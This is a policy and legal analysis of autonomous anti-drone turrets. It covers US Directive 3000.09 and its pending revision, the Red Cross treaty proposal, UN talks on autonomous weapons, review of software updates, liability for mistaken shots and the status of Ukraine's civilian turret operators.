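When a gun is aimed at people, the rule protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as surrendering or unable to fight. Software has trouble recognising surrender at long range, so an army might argue that its gun could not have detected it. Critics can answer that the army chose to replace a guard with that camera, and that a guard might have seen the raised hands. The critics have the better argument, because the army's standard would let it reduce its duties by buying worse cameras. No court seems to have settled whether to judge the army by what its camera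 could detect or by what a guard could have seen.

### Directive 3000.09

The laws of war don't specify how much of an attack a machine may carry out. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets American policy on this. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It sets no fixed level and doesn't require a person to approve each target. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy and helped write up the aircraft-identification experiments, said the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

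The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before soldiers use it. Weapons for which an operator selects each target or specific group of targets are semi-autonomous and don't need this review.

The directive also exempts some supervised weapons that fire by themselves. To qualify, a weapon must let an operator intervene before it does unacceptable damage. It must target materiel, meaning equipment rather than people, and provide local defence against attacks that leave little time to react or could overwhelm the defenders. A fixed gun must defend an installation with personnel, though it can stand elsewhere and defend the installation over a network.

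Applied to turrets, these rules give roughly the following results:

| Turret | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator selects every target, and the gun has no automatic mode | No |
| The gun fires by itself at drones attacking a staffed base, and an operator can stop it | No |
| The gun fires by itself at drones, and nobody can stop it | Yes |
| The gun fires by itself at people, and an operator can stop it | Yes |

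The directive doesn't bind Ukraine, but Kyiv's guns are a useful test of how it applies. If the requirement for an operator to press a button is only a software setting, the gun has an automatic mode. It would then count as autonomous and need the exemption, even if nobody ever used that mode. A staffed power station would probably qualify as an installation with personnel, but a road bridge might not.

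Permission to fire at any fast drone over a stretch of river for 20 minutes would also make the gun autonomous. The directive allows an operator to select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of aircraft, but a general class of targets is not a specific group. An operator can therefore select targets by approving the ten drones on the screen, but a commander's approval to fire at drones in general does not count as selecting them.

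The exemption removes only the senior review. The military still has to test the weapon, train its operators and obtain a legal review. Designers must also make the system's status clear to operators, which the crew of USS Gettysburg needed. But the directive allows for some mistakes, because it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

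### The overdue revision

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the Pentagon directive's latest update. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also requires a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

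The order gives little indication of what will change. WTOP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the update must account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities and that the memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. A weapon that chose its own targets could still respect the chain of command if a commander had authorised it to do so.

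An April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine suggests a looser approach. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." This is much closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the reply can both be true, because the doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official was describing current practice. But the official must have been using a narrow meaning of AI, since the automatic Phalanx selects and strikes targets by itself.

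Officials don't always follow existing rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, the finding about monitoring is relevant because Directive 3000.09 also relies on monitoring to reveal when an autonomous weapon needs more testing.

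### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, wants a treaty that goes further than the American directive. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the place, duration and circumstances of use, and it would require human supervision.

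Anti-drone turrets already meet most of these conditions. They fire at objects, a fixed gun reaches only a couple of kilometres, and commanders can limit automatic fire to an air-raid alert. An operator can watch and intervene, although how much that helps depends on the time available. The limit on situations of use is the hardest to meet, because the ICRC would generally keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. A gun firing over the Dnipro at night might comply, but one firing over apartment blocks probably would not, even if every target were a Shahed.

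The turrets' predictability is also doubtful. A recogniser that works well on targets against open sky can fail on targets in front of buildings, and users may not know how it will classify a new type of drone. A treaty could require tests for each kind of site, but negotiators would have to decide what error rate counts as predictable, and a gun with a known 5% error rate might still be too dangerous in some places.

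The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow border guns if a person approves each shot, because the proposal doesn't count such guns as autonomous. Most accounts say the guns in Korea and Gaza work this way, so their owners could keep them as long as the approval was real. The ban would mainly prevent owners from later letting the guns fire, without that approval, at anybody the software recognises as a person.

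Published tests of target recognition give little support to the hope that a future machine might distinguish soldiers from civilians better than a frightened conscript does. That hope is the basis of the usual objection to a ban, which is that it would lead to more deaths. A treaty could include a procedure for revising the ban if the evidence changed. A stronger objection is that some states would sign and others would cheat, because an inspector who looks at a turret can't easily tell whether its software waits for approval.

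### Two more years of UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the parties sent the subject back to a group of experts at the 2021 Review Conference after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits.

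The expert group has since worked on a draft known as the rolling text. Versions from 2025 would ban weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and set limits on targets, place and duration. They described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can select and engage targets without human intervention. For linked turrets, that wording could cover a gun, its radar and its command software together.

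Support for negotiations is broad in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The vote took place in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, so about 84% of members voted in favour. Such resolutions are not legally binding.

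The next Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Several formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected over procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

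The parties agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, while the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The agreement is some progress because the experts now have to produce something, but the states that blocked a treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

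The opponents have somewhat different reasons. In 2021 the American delegation said that a non-binding text would help clarify existing law. Russia has traditionally not wanted to limit its options in advance. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only weapons that have a whole set of extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started, so the ban would not cover any turret with a working off switch. In 2023 South Korea joined the United States and several allies in proposing draft articles based on existing law.

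Ukraine has reason to resist limits on guns that defend its cities. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not affect Ukraine's anti-drone turrets, but the proposed restriction on using autonomous weapons near civilians would concern it much more.

InfoCom, a Greek news site, reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW. Campaigners have long cited the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which willing states negotiated among themselves, as a precedent. But the United States, Russia, China, Israel and both Koreas never joined that treaty, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours announced that they were leaving it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage many governments and manufacturers, but it might not bind those most likely to build automatic border guns.

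### One update, many guns

The Protocol requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. This is fairly simple for a new rifle but harder for a networked turret, which can change overnight when its owner sends new recognition software to every gun.

Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of a modified autonomous weapon if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. It sets no threshold for how large the difference must be. Adding "person" to the classes a gun may fire at would clearly require a new review. Retraining the software on pictures of a new Russian drone probably would not, though it could make the gun more likely to fire at a friendly drone of similar shape. Smaller changes still need testing to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

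Reviewers also have to decide what counts as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover software that chooses targets and directs many weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. Suppose a program marks tracks as "hostile" and a separate turret fires at any track with that mark. Together they select and engage targets without an operator, but two reviewers who each looked at one part could miss this because the program only selects targets and the turret only fires at them.

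CSIS also urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, so it is not trying to slow such weapons down. It is right about the problem, but the directive may need less rewriting than CSIS suggests. The Pentagon's dictionary already defines a weapon system as a weapon and the related equipment it needs, which could include the program. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise favours an update. CSIS's own definition could also be too broad. If it covered any software whose actions can lead to a death, reviewers might have to approve changes to maps and radio schedules.

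Reviewers could examine each software version once for all identical guns, but they would have to check each site separately, because the background and the buildings behind the target differ. They would also need to test the linked system whenever a new sensor or command program joined it. Testing takes time because the software must handle about 3,000 independent harmless objects without a mistake before testers can be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000. A gun that detects 100 birds a day would take a month to collect that many. Testing on recorded video from many sites would be much quicker, but it can't show how a new version behaves in conditions that nobody has filmed.

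The Pentagon wants faster approvals for counter-drone weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memorandum that says lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If a manufacturer releases a new version every week, each one will arrive before a 10-day review of the previous version ends, so someone must quickly decide which changes are material. The manufacturer knows the changes best but has an incentive to call them minor.

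Officials must also use clearances that other agencies have already given, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is sensible for a radio or a gun mount but could be a mistake for recognition software, because a good result over a desert range is weak evidence of how the software will perform in a city. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction." Delay can kill people during a drone attack, but reviewers who must explain every refusal, and seldom an approval, will tend to approve.

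A separate Pentagon rule makes mistakes easier to trace. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 the rule has required a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams to record which AI models and versions they used to generate or test software. Turret owners could also install each update on a few guns first, so that a serious fault would not disable or cause errors across the whole network at once. This would delay improvements that the other guns might need urgently.

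### Who answers for a wrong shot

Suppose a turret in Kyiv shoots down a foreign medical aircraft on an agreed flight. One company's radar gave a wrong position, another company's software labelled the aircraft a drone, a third company's employee pressed the button, and Air Command had not withdrawn its permission to fire. Each party can say the accident would not have happened without someone else's mistake.

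Ukraine would still be responsible to the aircraft's home state. Under the rules the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and of private bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority. Shooting down aircraft with the Air Force's permission almost certainly counts as exercising that authority. The government could not avoid responsibility by blaming a contractor, though it could try to recover from the contractor any compensation it paid.

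Holding an individual criminally responsible is much harder. War crimes generally require intent, or at least some awareness of the risk, and an operator who honestly believed the label "drone" had neither. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but a software error is not a subordinate's crime. Critics call this a responsibility gap. Human mistakes in war can leave the same gap, as the Tornado inquiry showed when it found no single cause. Networks probably widen it, because there may be nobody in the chain who knew enough to see the danger.

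American policy tries to keep responsibility with commanders. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises NSPM-11 as leaving commanders at every level personally accountable for their obligations under it. That gives a commander a good reason to ask how the software fails. But it would be unfair to punish a commander for an error that the manufacturer knew about and concealed, so investigators need to see what each body knew and did:

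| Body | Possible mistake | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Radar owner | Wrong position or time | Raw measurements and last alignment check |
| Software maker | Wrong class | Software version, score and earlier test results |
| Operator's employer | Poor training or too many guns | Picture on the screen and time of each approval |
| Air Command | Permission for the wrong place or time | Text of the permission and list of friendly flights |

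An independent party should keep copies of the records, since any of these bodies could have a reason to get rid of its own. Even complete records may not help a resident injured by a stray bullet if nobody can tell which gun fired it. The state could compensate such people without requiring them to prove whose mistake it was, and resolve liability with its contractors later.

NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces is a precedent for sharing the cost between countries. When members' forces damage somebody's property in a host country and nobody can tell which force did it, the states concerned split the compensation equally. This arrangement doesn't cover war damage, but it could suit a case where one ally's gun, using another's radar, shoots down a drone in peacetime. The arrangement would not determine who should have stopped the shot.

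### Civilians at the controls

Many operators in Ukraine's private air-defence scheme are civilians with other jobs. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Firing at an enemy drone seems to be a clear case of direct participation, because the operator destroys a weapon to help one side.

A court would probably find that Kyiv's operators take a direct part in hostilities, at least during a shift. They work inside the national air-defence system, get targets and permission from the Air Force, and can't know whether a given drone is heading for a factory or an army depot. But an employee who shoots down a drone about to hit a confectionery factory could make a serious argument to the contrary, because ICRC guidance from 2009 says that civilians who use force only to defend themselves or others against unlawful attack are not taking part in hostilities.

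The consequences depend on whether they also count as members of the armed forces:

| Status | May Russia attack them? | If Russia captures them |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian taking a direct part | Only while they do so | It may prosecute them under its own law for acts that would be lawful for a soldier |
| Member of the armed forces | At any time, unless surrendering or defenceless | They are prisoners of war, and lawful acts of war are not crimes |

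Civilian status would therefore give a taxi driver who operates a turret two nights a week more legal protection on his days off, but a soldier's status would protect him better if Russian troops captured him. Lawyers disagree about how soon a person who fights regularly regains civilian protection. Employees far from the front are unlikely to be captured, but companies also protect sites in regions where the front can move.

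The Protocol counts organised units as part of a state's armed forces if they are under a command responsible to that state. Air Command's control over when the companies fire supports that status, but their private contracts and civilian managers weigh against it. Ukraine could remove much of the doubt by formally enrolling the operators, giving them a uniform or distinctive sign, and placing them under military discipline. That would make the scheme less attractive to businesses and recruits, who joined partly because it was not the army.

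Whatever the operators' status, the turrets and their command post are military objects that Russia may lawfully attack, subject to proportionality and precautions. A factory doesn't become a lawful target merely because a gun protects it, but the people inside are at greater risk. The Protocol requires defenders to avoid placing military objects near densely populated areas as far as feasible. A gun with a range of one or two kilometres has to be close to whatever it defends, so the companies should at least tell the people who work there how much the gun increases their risk.
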